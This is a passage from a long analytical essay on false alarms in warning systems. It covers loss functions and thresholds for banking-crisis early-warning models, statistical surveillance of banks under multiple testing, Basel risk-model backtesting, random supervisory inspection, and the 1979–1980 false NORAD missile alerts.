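| Alessi and Detken | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Sarlin | 0.5 | 0.1025 | 0.025 | −0.0775 | −310% |
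| Sarlin | 0.95 | 0.02375 | 0.0475 | 0.02375 | 50% |

The second row can be illustrated with 1,000 periods, of which 50 precede a crisis and 950 are calm. The model misses 15 of the 50 and raises 190 false alarms, for a total of 205 errors. Never raising an alert would produce only 50 errors, so if both kinds are equally bad, the supervisor should ignore the model. With a weight of 0.95, each miss counts as much as 19 false alarms, and the same model removes half of the avoidable loss.

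The first and third rows agree because they express the same preference. Sarlin and von Schweinitz show that the two loss functions always lead to the same threshold if one converts the weights using the base rate. The disagreement is about which weight a policymaker can sensibly choose. Sarlin's weight describes how bad one error is compared with another, which someone can at least try to estimate. Alessi and Detken's weight has that meaning only once one knows the base rate, and it would have to change whenever the estimate of the base rate changed.

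Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, replied that Sarlin's measure is too sensitive to small changes in the weight and hard to use for policy. The example partly supports this. The model is worse than never raising an alert at a weight of 0.8, best at 0.95, and worse than always raising an alert at 0.99. But these small changes in the weight greatly change how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, from four times as bad at 0.8 to 99 times as bad at 0.99. The model is useful whenever a miss is between about 5.4 and 51 times as bad as a false alarm, which is quite a wide range.

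It is unclear whether the true ratio lies in that range. Suppose, for illustration, that tightening policy needlessly costs 1 per cent of GDP. The ratio would be 11 to 22 if a timely warning could avert the whole loss from crises like those in Sweden, Finland and Italy, but about 4 to 7 if policy could avert only a third of it, in which case the model might not be worth having. Sarlin and von Schweinitz consider 4 the most realistic of the ratios they tested.

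### Thresholds fitted to the past

Economists usually estimate crisis probabilities from past data, try every threshold on the same data and keep the one with the lowest loss. Sarlin and von Schweinitz argue that this procedure fits the threshold to noise. They simulated indicators that had no connection with the simulated crises, so the true usefulness was zero. In the published version, the best-fitting threshold still had a usefulness of 0.055 with 100 observations and 0.0115 with 1,000. The figure fell to 0.0034 with 10,000 observations, but no data set on banking crises is nearly that large.

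Sarlin and von Schweinitz instead propose fixing the threshold at 1 − μ before looking at any data. This is the general cost rule with a weight in place of a cost ratio. They prove that it minimises Sarlin's loss function however many periods there are at each level of risk. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are right, so that, for example, a crisis follows one in five of the periods it rates at 20 per cent.

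A variant includes the preference in the estimation. With μ at 0.8, the modeller gives each pre-crisis quarter four times the weight of a calm one when fitting the logit, then raises an alert whenever the estimated probability is above 50 per cent.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz tested all three methods on a model of financial crises by Lo Duca and Peltonen. The model uses 14 indicators for 28 countries from 1990 to 2010 and defines a crisis by extreme values of an index of financial market stress. They first estimated the model on data up to early 2005, then re-estimated it every quarter until mid-2009, using only the information available at each date. The table gives the losses for μ = 0.8, measured in false alarms, with each miss counting as four false alarms.

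| Method | Pre-crisis quarters caught, of 164 | Calm quarters flagged, of 187 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fitted to past data | 104 | 132 | 372 |
| Preferences in the estimation | 113 | 128 | 332 |
| Threshold fixed at 20% | 117 | 146 | 334 |
| Always raising an alert | 164 | 187 | 187 |

The alternatives reduced the loss by about a tenth. In Hong Kong they would have given a warning four quarters earlier than the fitted threshold, which gave one only two quarters before the crisis. But every version did much worse than raising an alert in every country in every quarter. The three methods had detection rates of 63 to 71 per cent and false-alarm rates of 68 to 78 per cent, so an alert gave almost no information about which quarters were dangerous. The period included the run-up to the global financial crisis, and nearly half of the tested quarters preceded a crisis, compared with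 19 per cent in the earlier data. Nobody could have known in 2005 that the share would be so high, so always raising an alert is a harsh standard of comparison.

The case against fitted thresholds is also less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. Sarlin and von Schweinitz write that their alternatives were nearly always better on average, but in this test the fitted threshold had the lower loss when μ was 0.5 or 0.95. In simulations with a real link between indicators and crises, the alternatives did better only slightly more than half the time. Their average was better because fitted thresholds had larger losses when they were wrong, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. For a model of currency crises, the fixed threshold did better at most weights in the 2017 working paper, but the range in which the fitted one did better was larger in the published version.

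Stability is the better argument for a fixed threshold. With μ at 0.8, the fitted threshold moved between about 13 and 28 per cent over four years, and its movements had no systematic connection to how common crises were. A country whose estimated risk stayed at 20 per cent could have received an alert in one quarter and none in the next, and its central bank would have had trouble explaining the change in policy.

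### The record on new data

The record of early-warning models suggests that they can detect some of the build-up of risk before a banking crisis but can't reliably predict when the crisis will come. After the 2008 crisis, former US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went further, saying that the cause, timing and severity of such crises are all unpredictable.

The best-known indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and the long-run trend of that ratio. Alessi and Detken tested a worldwide version on 18 OECD countries between 1979 and 2002. It flagged 82 per cent of the quarters before a costly boom in asset prices and 32 per cent of the other quarters. A supervisor needs only one timely warning, and the indicator signalled at least once around the start of 95 per cent of the booms, on average more than a year ahead. Calculating the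 trend differently lowered the false-alarm rate from 32 to 15 per cent, but it also lowered the detection rate from 82 to 55 per cent.

These figures overstate how well the indicators work, because Alessi and Detken chose the threshold after seeing which booms had turned out badly. The events to be predicted were also booms followed by weak growth, which are more common than banking crises. The indicators' later performance is a better test. From 2005 to 2007, before the worst crisis in decades, the global credit gap gave persistent warnings, while the global money gap gave none, although it had done almost as well on the earlier data.

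The gap is also hard to measure in real time, because its trend depends on data that statisticians later revise and on how credit changes afterwards. Edge and Meisenzahl warned in 2011 that early estimates of the gap were unreliable and that this mattered for the capital rules based on it.

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) used credit growth and asset price growth together to predict crises. It covered 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, with a crisis starting in 4 per cent of country-years. A country is in the "red zone" when its credit growth over three years is in the top fifth of the sample and its asset price growth is in the top third. The paper applies this rule separately to business credit with share prices and to household credit with house prices. A crisis began within three years after 45 per cent of country-years in the business red zone, 37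 per cent of those in the household red zone and about 7 per cent of those in normal conditions.

In the sample, 64 per cent of crises followed a red zone of either kind within three years, so the rule missed 36 per cent. The false-alarm rate was fairly low, at around 7 per cent for the household red zone alone. That zone covered 114 of about 1,100 country-years, and 37 per cent of the 114 preceded a crisis, which leaves about 72 false alarms among nearly 1,000 calm years. Counting the business red zone as well would raise the rate.

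Some of the false alarms were early warnings of real crises. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis came in 2007. With a three-year horizon, the warnings of 2002 and 2003 count as false, but a supervisor who acted on them might have prevented much of the lending that later went bad.

Conditions abroad matter too. In 2007 Germany was far from both red zones, but 33 per cent of the countries in the sample were in the business red zone and 36 per cent in the household red zone. When Greenwood and colleagues included those countries in the model, Germany's estimated chance of a crisis within three years was 37 per cent. Germany had a crisis in 2008.

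If 40 per cent of warnings precede a crisis, acting on them is worthwhile when the harm averted is more than 1.5 times the cost of acting on a false alarm. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that doing nothing makes sense only if false alarms are implausibly costly compared with missed crises. This seems right for mild measures such as somewhat higher capital requirements, but it depends on the 40 per cent figure being reliable. The main results use cut-offs calculated from the whole sample, including the years after each warning. Cut-offs recalculated each year from past data gave similar results, but those fixed on data from before 2000 gave weaker ones.

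Machine learning has improved the models somewhat. *Toward robust early-warning models* (Holopainen and Sarlin, 2015) compared about a dozen methods on 15 European Union countries. Neural networks and k-nearest neighbours, which finds the most similar past quarters and counts how many preceded a crisis, did better than logit models. Averages of several methods did better still. Many differences between individual methods were not statistically significant. Part of the comparison divided the quarters at random between fitting and testing, which favours k-nearest neighbours because it can find the quarter just before or after the one in the test. But the ranking held up in a second comparison that used only past data.

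A perfect detection rate can mean little if the alarm is on much of the time, as a recent study of cryptocurrency markets shows. Farzulla and Maksakov (2026), in *ASRI*, built an index of stress in these markets and tested it on four crises in 2022 and 2023. With thresholds set only on data from before each crisis, the index detected all four. For the first two, however, the alarm was on for 47 to 59 per cent of the index's history, and only 11 to 13 per cent of the time it was on was close to a crisis. A standard measure of expected volatility in the US stock market distinguished crisis days from other days just as well. Farzulla and Maksakov also ran their significance test on arbitrary dates, and about 60 per cent of them came out as significant at a level where only 5 per cent should have.

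### Too few crises to learn from

Holopainen and Sarlin's data set has more than 2,000 quarterly observations for most indicators but only 15 crises. Quarters before the same crisis are nearly identical, so the number of crises limits what anyone can learn from the data. If a model detects 10 of the 15, its detection rate is 67 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 38 to 88 per cent. That range covers models that many supervisors would find nearly useless as well as excellent ones. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the crises as independent, although many of them began in 2008.

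A single country would have to wait 430 years to observe ten crises, so researchers pool data across countries and assume that the same level of credit growth is about equally dangerous everywhere. Alessi and Detken found that the danger differed between countries, with the best threshold for the global credit gap at the 40th percentile in one and the 85th in another. Separate thresholds for each country would fit the past better, but each would be based on only one or two crises.

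Researchers also disagree about which crises occurred. Greenwood and colleagues compare three lists of crises, with base rates of 2.6, 3.6 and 4.0 per cent a year for the country-years that each covers. Only one list records a British crisis in 1984, so a warning about Britain in 1983 would be correct according to that list and a false alarm according to the other two.

Daníelsson and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental, because each crisis has a new mechanism. In 2008 it involved American mortgages, complex securities and guarantees that spanned several regulators' jurisdictions. They argued in 2019 that an AI system trained on all the financial data from 1990 to 2007 would have learned nothing about the coming crisis. The success of simple credit indicators counts against the strongest version of this claim, since one can notice that lending has grown dangerously fast without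 knowing which loans will fail. Current AI models can also draw on economic theory and earlier history, but their training data covers the 2008 crisis too, so it is hard to test fairly whether they would have predicted it.

### Alarms that prevent what they predict

Even a large sample would not show how good a model is once supervisors act on its alerts. If a central bank responds to an alert and no crisis follows, the alert counts as a false alarm, even if the response prevented the crisis. Alessi and Detken note that a central banker who prevents a crisis may be criticized for keeping monetary policy too tight, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

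The effect on the statistics can be large. Take the model that flags 35 of the 50 pre-crisis periods in a sample of 1,000 periods, along with 190 calm ones. Suppose policy prevents the crises that would have followed 18 of those 35. The data then show 32 pre-crisis periods, 17 of them flagged. The model's apparent detection rate falls from 70 to 53 per cent and its precision from 16 to 8 per cent, although the model is no worse than before. If policy had prevented every crisis the model predicted, its detection rate would appear to be zero. A supervisor who re-estimated the model on these data would conclude that credit growth was fairly harmless, and might stop responding to it.

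This bias was probably small in the older data. Alessi and Detken cite a study of Australia, Germany, Japan and the United States that found no sign that central banks raised interest rates to restrain booms. Since 2008, however, many countries have introduced capital requirements that rise when credit grows quickly. The more often these requirements prevent crises, the harder it is to tell from the past decade's records whether the warnings were right.

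Greenwood and colleagues find that red zones also predict sharp falls in GDP, and that banking crises explain only part of this. Some apparent false alarms therefore preceded another kind of harm, so it can help to check what else followed an alert. Supervisors could also record what they did after each alert and judge the model on the alerts they ignored. This test would have its own bias, because supervisors are most likely to ignore warnings they already have reason to doubt.

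## Daily surveillance of many banks at once

Early-warning models produce a result for each country a few times a year. Supervisors also watch individual banks, for which they have new figures every trading day, such as share prices and trading losses. The extra data makes the work easier in some ways, but each new figure for each bank is another chance of a false alarm.

### How false alarms add up

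Suppose a supervisor tests 100 healthy banks every day with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If the tests are independent, the chance of a day without any false alarm is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. Over a year of 250 trading days, the supervisor would run 25,000 tests and get about 250 false alarms.

Real bank shares tend to rise and fall together, so the tests are not independent. The expected number of false alarms is still 250, but they fall on fewer days.

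A supervisor can keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to at most 5 per cent by using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. With 25,000 tests a year, each test may have a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 500,000. The correction also works for dependent tests, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

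The stricter threshold makes detection much worse. In the bell-curve example from the first section, a dangerous account (here a troubled bank) has a mean reading three standard deviations above a harmless one. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent puts the threshold at 2.33, which catches 75 per cent of troubled banks on the first day. A rate of 1 in 500,000 raises the threshold to 4.61, which catches 5 per cent. If the trouble lasts and each day's noise is independent, the average wait for an alert rises from a little over one day to 19. For weaker trouble, which shifts the reading by only one standard deviation, the average wait rises from 11 days to about 26 years.

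Most of that delay comes from judging every day on its own. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review methods that add up evidence over time. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score W for each bank:

W today = larger of 0 and (W yesterday + log of today's likelihood ratio)

Readings typical of a troubled bank push the score up and ordinary ones pull it down, but never below zero, so years of good health can't hide a recent change. The bank triggers an alert when W crosses a threshold. The average time to a false alarm when nothing is wrong is called the average run length, and for long run lengths the delay in detecting a real change is approximately

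delay = log of the average run length / average evidence per day

For a shift of one standard deviation, the evidence is 0.5 a day. The formula then gives a delay of 9 days if false alarms at each bank are 100 days apart on average, and 26 days if they are 500,000 days apart. The delay only about triples when false alarms become 5,000 times rarer, and 26 days compares with 26 years for the one-day test. The formula assumes that the supervisor knows what readings from a troubled bank look like, and the delay is longer if that has to be estimated. A delay of a month is tolerable when bad loans are slowly eroding a bank's capital, but too long to be useful in a run on deposits.

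### How supervisors test banks' risk models

Banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements must forecast how much they might lose from trading. The usual forecast is the value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only a small share of days, here 1 per cent. Supervisors count how often losses exceeded the forecast in 250 trading days. An accurate model should have two or three of these exceptions.

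The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* reports that a threshold of five exceptions would reject 10.8 per cent of accurate models. It would also accept 12.8 per cent of models whose forecasts hold on only 97 per cent of days, and 43.9 per cent of models whose forecasts hold on 98 per cent. Raising the threshold to seven would cut false alarms to 1.4 per cent of accurate models, but would accept 37.5 per cent of models whose forecasts hold on 97 per cent of days.

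The Committee decided that no single threshold was good enough, so it defined three zones. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone. With five to nine it is in the amber zone, where the supervisor should ask for more information about the bank's model, and a multiplier in the capital requirement normally rises from 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.92. With ten or more it is in the red zone, and the multiplier is 2. An accurate model has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of producing that many exceptions. Swets and colleagues recommended this kind of graded response, with a mild step when the evidence is weak.

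The 10.8 per cent applies to one test. If the supervisor tests a bank's accurate model on fresh data every year for ten years, the chance of at least one result outside the green zone is 68 per cent.

### A test that can run every day

Dimitriadis and Hoga (2026), in *Systemic Risk Surveillance*, wanted a test that a supervisor could repeat daily without this build-up. Their subject is forecasts of systemic risk, the danger that banks get into trouble together. They use a measure called CoVaR, which is a bank's value at risk on days when the whole market is doing badly. In their main application both levels are 5 per cent:

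- the market's loss exceeds its value at risk on 5 per cent of days;
- on 5 per cent of those bad days, the bank's loss exceeds its CoVaR.

Suppose the market's value at risk is 3 per cent and a bank's CoVaR is 12 per cent. Then the market should lose more than 3 per cent on one day in 20, and the bank should lose more than 12 per cent on one in 20 of those days, so both losses should occur together on one trading day in 400. A reverse version measures how badly the market does when a bank is in distress.

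An ordinary test limits the chance of rejecting a correct forecasting model on one occasion. If someone repeats the test every day, it will almost certainly reject a correct model eventually. Dimitriadis and Hoga limit the chance of any false rejection during a fixed monitoring period. In their application, the limit is 10 per cent over 1,000 trading days, or about four years.

Every day the procedure checks the last 250 trading days for days when the market's loss exceeded its value at risk (12 or 13 are expected) and days when a bank's loss also exceeded its CoVaR (fewer than one is expected). From each record it calculates a detector, the average of two standardised scores. The first score measures how far the number of exceedances is from the expected number, in either direction. The second measures how unevenly they are spaced, using the Gini coefficient, which is normally used to measure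 income inequality. Clustered exceedances suggest that the forecasts adapt too slowly when conditions change.

The thresholds come from simulation. If the forecasts are correct, market exceedances occur independently with a 5 per cent chance on a given day, and joint exceedances with a 0.25 per cent chance, whatever the distribution of share returns. A computer can generate thousands of artificial histories under these conditions, run the detector on each and record its highest value. A threshold that only 10 per cent of these maxima reach gives a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in the period. Textbook formulas for thresholds assume large samples, which is a poor assumption for joint exceedances because they occur on average only once in 400 days.

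Each bank has its own detector, so the supervisor can see which bank set off an alarm. Nobody knows exactly how the banks' exceedances depend on one another. Dimitriadis and Hoga add up the false-alarm chances as in a Bonferroni correction, but subtract the cases in which a bank's detector and the market's both give a false alarm, which they can count in the simulation. This makes the thresholds slightly less strict.

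In 5,000 simulated histories with correct forecasts, the false-alarm rate over the whole period was about 10 per cent with one bank and between 6 and 8 per cent with ten. The correction is only mildly too cautious for ten banks, though the simulations don't cover hundreds. The rate rose to as much as 20 per cent when the forecasts came from a model of the right form with parameters estimated from limited past data. Dimitriadis and Hoga treat these alarms as legitimate rejections because the forecasts were slightly wrong, but a supervisor who has to follow up each one might call them false alarms. Detection was better when the model became wrong early in the period and by a large amount.

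They then applied the procedure to Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, using two forecasting models. One was deliberately crude, with fixed correlations between banks and extreme losses no more common than a bell curve predicts. The other let correlations change and extreme losses be more common. Neither model set off an alarm in the calm years from 2013 to 2016. The CoVaR detectors caught the crude model failing in all three turbulent periods: the global financial crisis, the Covid pandemic and the period that included the US tariff announcements of April 2025. In the financial crisis, the alarm pointed to Wells Fargo, which relied heavily on mortgage lending.

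According to the paper's introduction, the procedure could not reject the better model's forecasts, yet the results include an alarm from that model's market detector after the pandemic began. More importantly, an alarm means that a forecasting model is wrong, not that a bank will fail. A bank that learns its model understates joint losses can replace the model or hold more capital. But the test needs exceedances, so some of the losses will already have happened before the alarm. Four periods chosen with hindsight also can't show how often the alarms would come in time to be useful.

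### Other limits on accumulated errors

Dimitriadis and Hoga limit the chance of any false alarm. A supervisor could instead fix the average time between false alarms, as CUSUM does. This is easy to plan for, but an average that is acceptable for one bank can be too short for the whole system. If each of 100 banks has a false alarm every 1,000 days on average, the system has one about every ten days.

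A third option is to cap the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false. If 40 banks are in trouble and the supervisor flags all of them plus two healthy ones, the two false alarms hardly matter. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that such a cap conflicts with a finite average time between false alarms. If no bank is in trouble and the supervisor reports at the first alert, everything in that report is false, even if the alert took 10,000 days to arrive. Any method that is bound to raise a false alarm eventually therefore has a false discovery rate of 100 per cent in that case.

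One compromise lets the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring. For a 5 per cent limit over 400 days, the supervisor allows an error of 0.05/400 per day. A test of this approach used 100 simulated series, some of which shifted by half a standard deviation on day 101. Each series had a score for the evidence of a change, and the rules being compared differed in how high that score had to be to trigger an alert.

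| Score needed for an alert | Chance of any false alarm in 400 days if nothing changes | Days to find 8 of 10 changed series | Days to find 40 of 50 changed series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| 800,000 | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| 800,000 divided by the number of series flagged | 3% | 85 | 77 |

The first rule ignores the number of series and almost always gives a false alarm. The second applies a Bonferroni correction. Under the third, a single series must score 800,000 to be flagged, but if 50 series all score above 16,000, the supervisor flags all of them. When 50 series have changed, the third rule takes only nine days longer than the first to flag them. It works better for trouble that affects many banks at once than for one bank failing alone.

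The best limit depends on what an alert triggers. If each alert takes an analyst an hour to check, the supervisor should limit the number of false alarms per month. If an alert leads to a public announcement that could start a run, even one false alarm in several years may be too many, so the supervisor should limit the chance of having any. Capping the share of alerts that are false helps to keep analysts' trust, but such a cap can be far too strict for rare threats. A supervisor who alerts only when 95 per cent sure treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed threat, which makes little sense if an alert leads to a phone call and a missed threat leads to a bank failure.

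### The defender's dilemma

All these methods need a list of series to watch, but Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that the worst threats are not on anyone's list. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) describes a "defender's dilemma" in which attackers need to find only one weakness in a system that supervisors have to guard in full. Attackers therefore need far fewer resources than supervisors, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to widen the gap.

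They also argue that the next unintended crisis will almost inevitably start somewhere the authorities are not watching, because the authorities guard against whatever caused the last one. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, no authority could see the whole market for mortgage securities.

*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) argues that even a supervisor who could monitor every possible threat and give each a probability would still have to choose notification thresholds without knowing the error rates. Because the system is so complex and the measurements so noisy, there would be very many notifications, most of them false. Such intrusive monitoring might also have a chilling effect, leading banks to give up useful risk-taking.

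The argument about false alarms is sound, and the arithmetic at the start of this section supports it. However, the dilemma is less one-sided than it looks, because an attack that takes several steps has to escape notice at each of them. If each of ten steps has an independent 20 per cent chance of detection, the attacker gets through unseen only 11 per cent of the time. But a threshold low enough to catch a fifth of such steps will also raise many false alarms.

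The claim about crises is harder to test, because after any crisis one can say that supervisors were not looking in the right place. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warns against such inferences because a prudent bank under good supervision can still fail through bad luck. There is also a selection effect, because the crises that supervisors prevent are never counted. Suppose supervisors watch the places where half of all dangers arise, and prevent 90 per cent of those dangers. Then 91 per cent of the remaining crises will come from places they were not watching, even if they had divided their attention perfectly.

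Individual bank failures give a clearer test, and supervisors are already watching most of these banks closely before they fail. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) studied about 10,000 US banks between 2000 and 2023, of which around 550 failed. Examiners rate banks from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). In the last year before failure, 70 per cent of ratings were 5 and only 7 per cent were 1 or 2. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 with a rating of 2, was an exception.

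The ratings detect about 75 per cent of banks that fail within a year at a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent, or close to 90 per cent at a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent. If 0.3 per cent of banks fail in a year, roughly one alert in five is correct at the first setting and one in 20 at the second. These figures overstate the ratings' accuracy, since supervisors themselves usually decide when to close a failing bank. Over longer horizons, simple figures from the banks' accounts predict failure better than the ratings do.

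Those accounts are public. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) used US records going back to 1863 and found that failures were highly predictable from mounting losses, falling solvency and growing reliance on expensive funding. This is strong evidence against the idea that banks usually fail for unforeseeable reasons. It is weaker evidence about systemic crises, which are Danielsson and Uthemann's main concern. They accept that data are plentiful for the routine supervision of single banks.

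### Random inspection

Supervisors can make gaps in surveillance harder for an attacker to find by choosing at random which banks to inspect. Suppose there are 20 large banks, where an attack would do 10 units of harm, and 80 small ones, where it would do 1. The supervisor can inspect ten banks at a time, and an inspection always stops an attack. The attacker knows the selection rule but not which banks are drawn, and attacks the bank with the highest expected harm.

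| Rule for choosing ten banks | Chance of inspection, large bank | Chance of inspection, small bank | Expected harm from the attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known list of ten large banks | 100% or 0% | 0% | 10 |
| At random from all banks | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| At random, in proportion to possible harm | 36% | 4% | 6.4 |
| At random from the large banks only | 50% | 0% | 5 |

If the attacker knows which banks are guarded, the defender's dilemma applies in full, because the attacker can go to an unguarded large bank. Randomly choosing which large banks to guard halves the harm. This is the best rule available here, even though it leaves the 80 small banks unguarded. An attack on a small bank would do only 1 unit of harm, so the attacker still prefers a large bank, despite a 50 per cent risk of being stopped.

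In this example, dividing attention among banks in proportion to possible harm works better than treating them all alike, but it is not the best rule. It is the best rule when the benefit of an extra hour at a bank is inversely proportional to the hours already spent there. That may be closer to real supervision than assuming that an inspection always works. The calculation also has to include how likely trouble is at each bank and how much an inspection can do about it.

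Surprise examinations also prevent banks from tidying up their accounts beforehand. In the United States, supervisors announce examinations well ahead, and Correia and colleagues found that banks become slightly more likely to correct their published accounts in the two months before one. The rate of corrections jumps when the examiners arrive. They also cite work by Passalacqua and others showing that Italian banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing after unexpected examinations. This suggests that surprise visits uncover hidden losses, but it does not show how much better they are than announced ones.

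Randomness matters less when the threat does not react to the supervisor. Halme and Koivunen describe a simple rotation in which a supervisor who can watch only one series at a time stays with it until its CUSUM score returns to zero, then moves to the next. When false alarms must be very rare, this detects a change in a single series almost as fast as watching all of them would, because most of the delay comes from gathering evidence on the right series and finding it adds little. Another method watches the series with the highest scores but raises the score of every unwatched series slightly at each step, so that none goes unwatched indefinitely.

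US bank supervision resembles this second method. Regulators examine most banks every 12 or 18 months whatever their condition, and troubled banks more often. The average gap between examinations is 415 days, but it falls to 177 days in the last year before a failure. The regular examinations limit how long a problem can grow unnoticed at a bank that looks healthy.

Giving more attention to one group of banks still means giving less to another. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) used the working hours of Federal Reserve supervisors to estimate that supervisors give disproportionate weight to large banks, especially after 2008. The shift towards large banks raised the average risk across all banks. It may still have been right, because that average gives every bank equal weight even though the failure of a large bank does far more damage.

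Neither random visits nor attention weighted by harm fully answers Danielsson and Uthemann's argument, because both need someone to recognise the danger when they see it. Random inspection works best against things people are hiding. An examiner who picked a large bank at random in 2006 might well have found mortgage securities on its books, but those books would not have shown how much of the same risk other banks held.

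## Warning of a missile attack

A government that fires nuclear missiles because of a false warning cannot call them back, whereas a bank supervisor who acts on a false alarm can usually undo most of the harm. If the government dismisses a real warning, it may lose its leaders, command posts and many of its missiles before it can respond. It also has very little time to decide. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine offshore could have arrived much sooner.

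Two US senators investigated a series of false alarms in 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes a system with two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and that centre's backup in Maryland. The satellites and some of the radars also sent their data directly to all four posts.

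### Graded responses

Many harmless events can look like an attack. Some natural events give off infrared light similar to a missile's, old rockets fall out of orbit, and the Soviet Union launched missiles for training. Officers dealt with possible warnings in a series of conference calls, each with more senior people than the last. Hart and Goldwater give these counts.

| Conference | Who takes part and what may follow | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
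|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers discuss a harmless event or a change to the sensors | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers compare the data from different sensors | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers join, and bombers and airborne command posts may prepare to escape | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | The president joins and decides whether to retaliate | 0 | 0 |

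Duty officers evaluated about two possible threats a week, and there was one threat assessment conference for every 37 evaluations. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists one more threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the incident below that level. For each year from 1977 to 1983, *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives between 43 and 255 display conferences, evidently excluding routine ones, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences.

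Under the cost rule, each step needs its own threshold. Starting the bombers' engines uses fuel and may alarm the other side, but it lets the aircraft escape if the attack is real. Launching missiles needs far stronger evidence. If a mistaken launch were as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, a launch would be justified only if the probability of an attack were above 50 per cent. The threshold should be higher if submarines would survive the attack and could retaliate later, because the government would then lose less by waiting.

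Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and an attack would certainly lead to a threat assessment conference. With two false conferences a year, the odds that any given conference concerns a real attack are 1 to 2,000. Before launching, a president would need further evidence that is at least 2,000 times more likely in a real attack than in a false alarm.

Nobody can measure the detection rate for a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. The satellites detected every Scud missile that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, so they probably miss few launches of larger missiles. But not every launch is an attack, and in March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as a training exercise. Odom (1980) told the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on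 Missile Warning* that the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Those possible paths were enough to prompt a threat assessment conference.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, the screens at the command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command US forces in a nuclear war took off without him on board.

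Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the checks in a report to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the data directly from the sensors did not match the display. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars showed none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on NORAD's screen. The officers dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from the first appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

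The common explanation of the incident, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, is doubtful. It appears in many accounts, including *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). The data did come from a simulated attack, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the error to software under test, which somehow sent the simulation to the live display. Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote in March 1980 that tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

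Accounts also differ on what the nuclear forces did. Kimball (2019) writes that US bombers and missiles went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his report was top secret and written within two weeks of the event, so it probably deserves more weight than later retellings.

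In the most famous story, William Odom supposedly rang Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom, his military assistant, rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The story comes from Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, who published it in 1996 as Brzezinski had told it. Gates mentions exercise tapes, which suggests the November 1979 warning, but PBS says that warning came shortly before 9 a.m. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour much better. The story may well combine two incidents.

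### The failed component of June 1980

At 2.26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. NORAD told SAC by telephone that it had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to start their engines, because the rules then required this for any indication of an attack.

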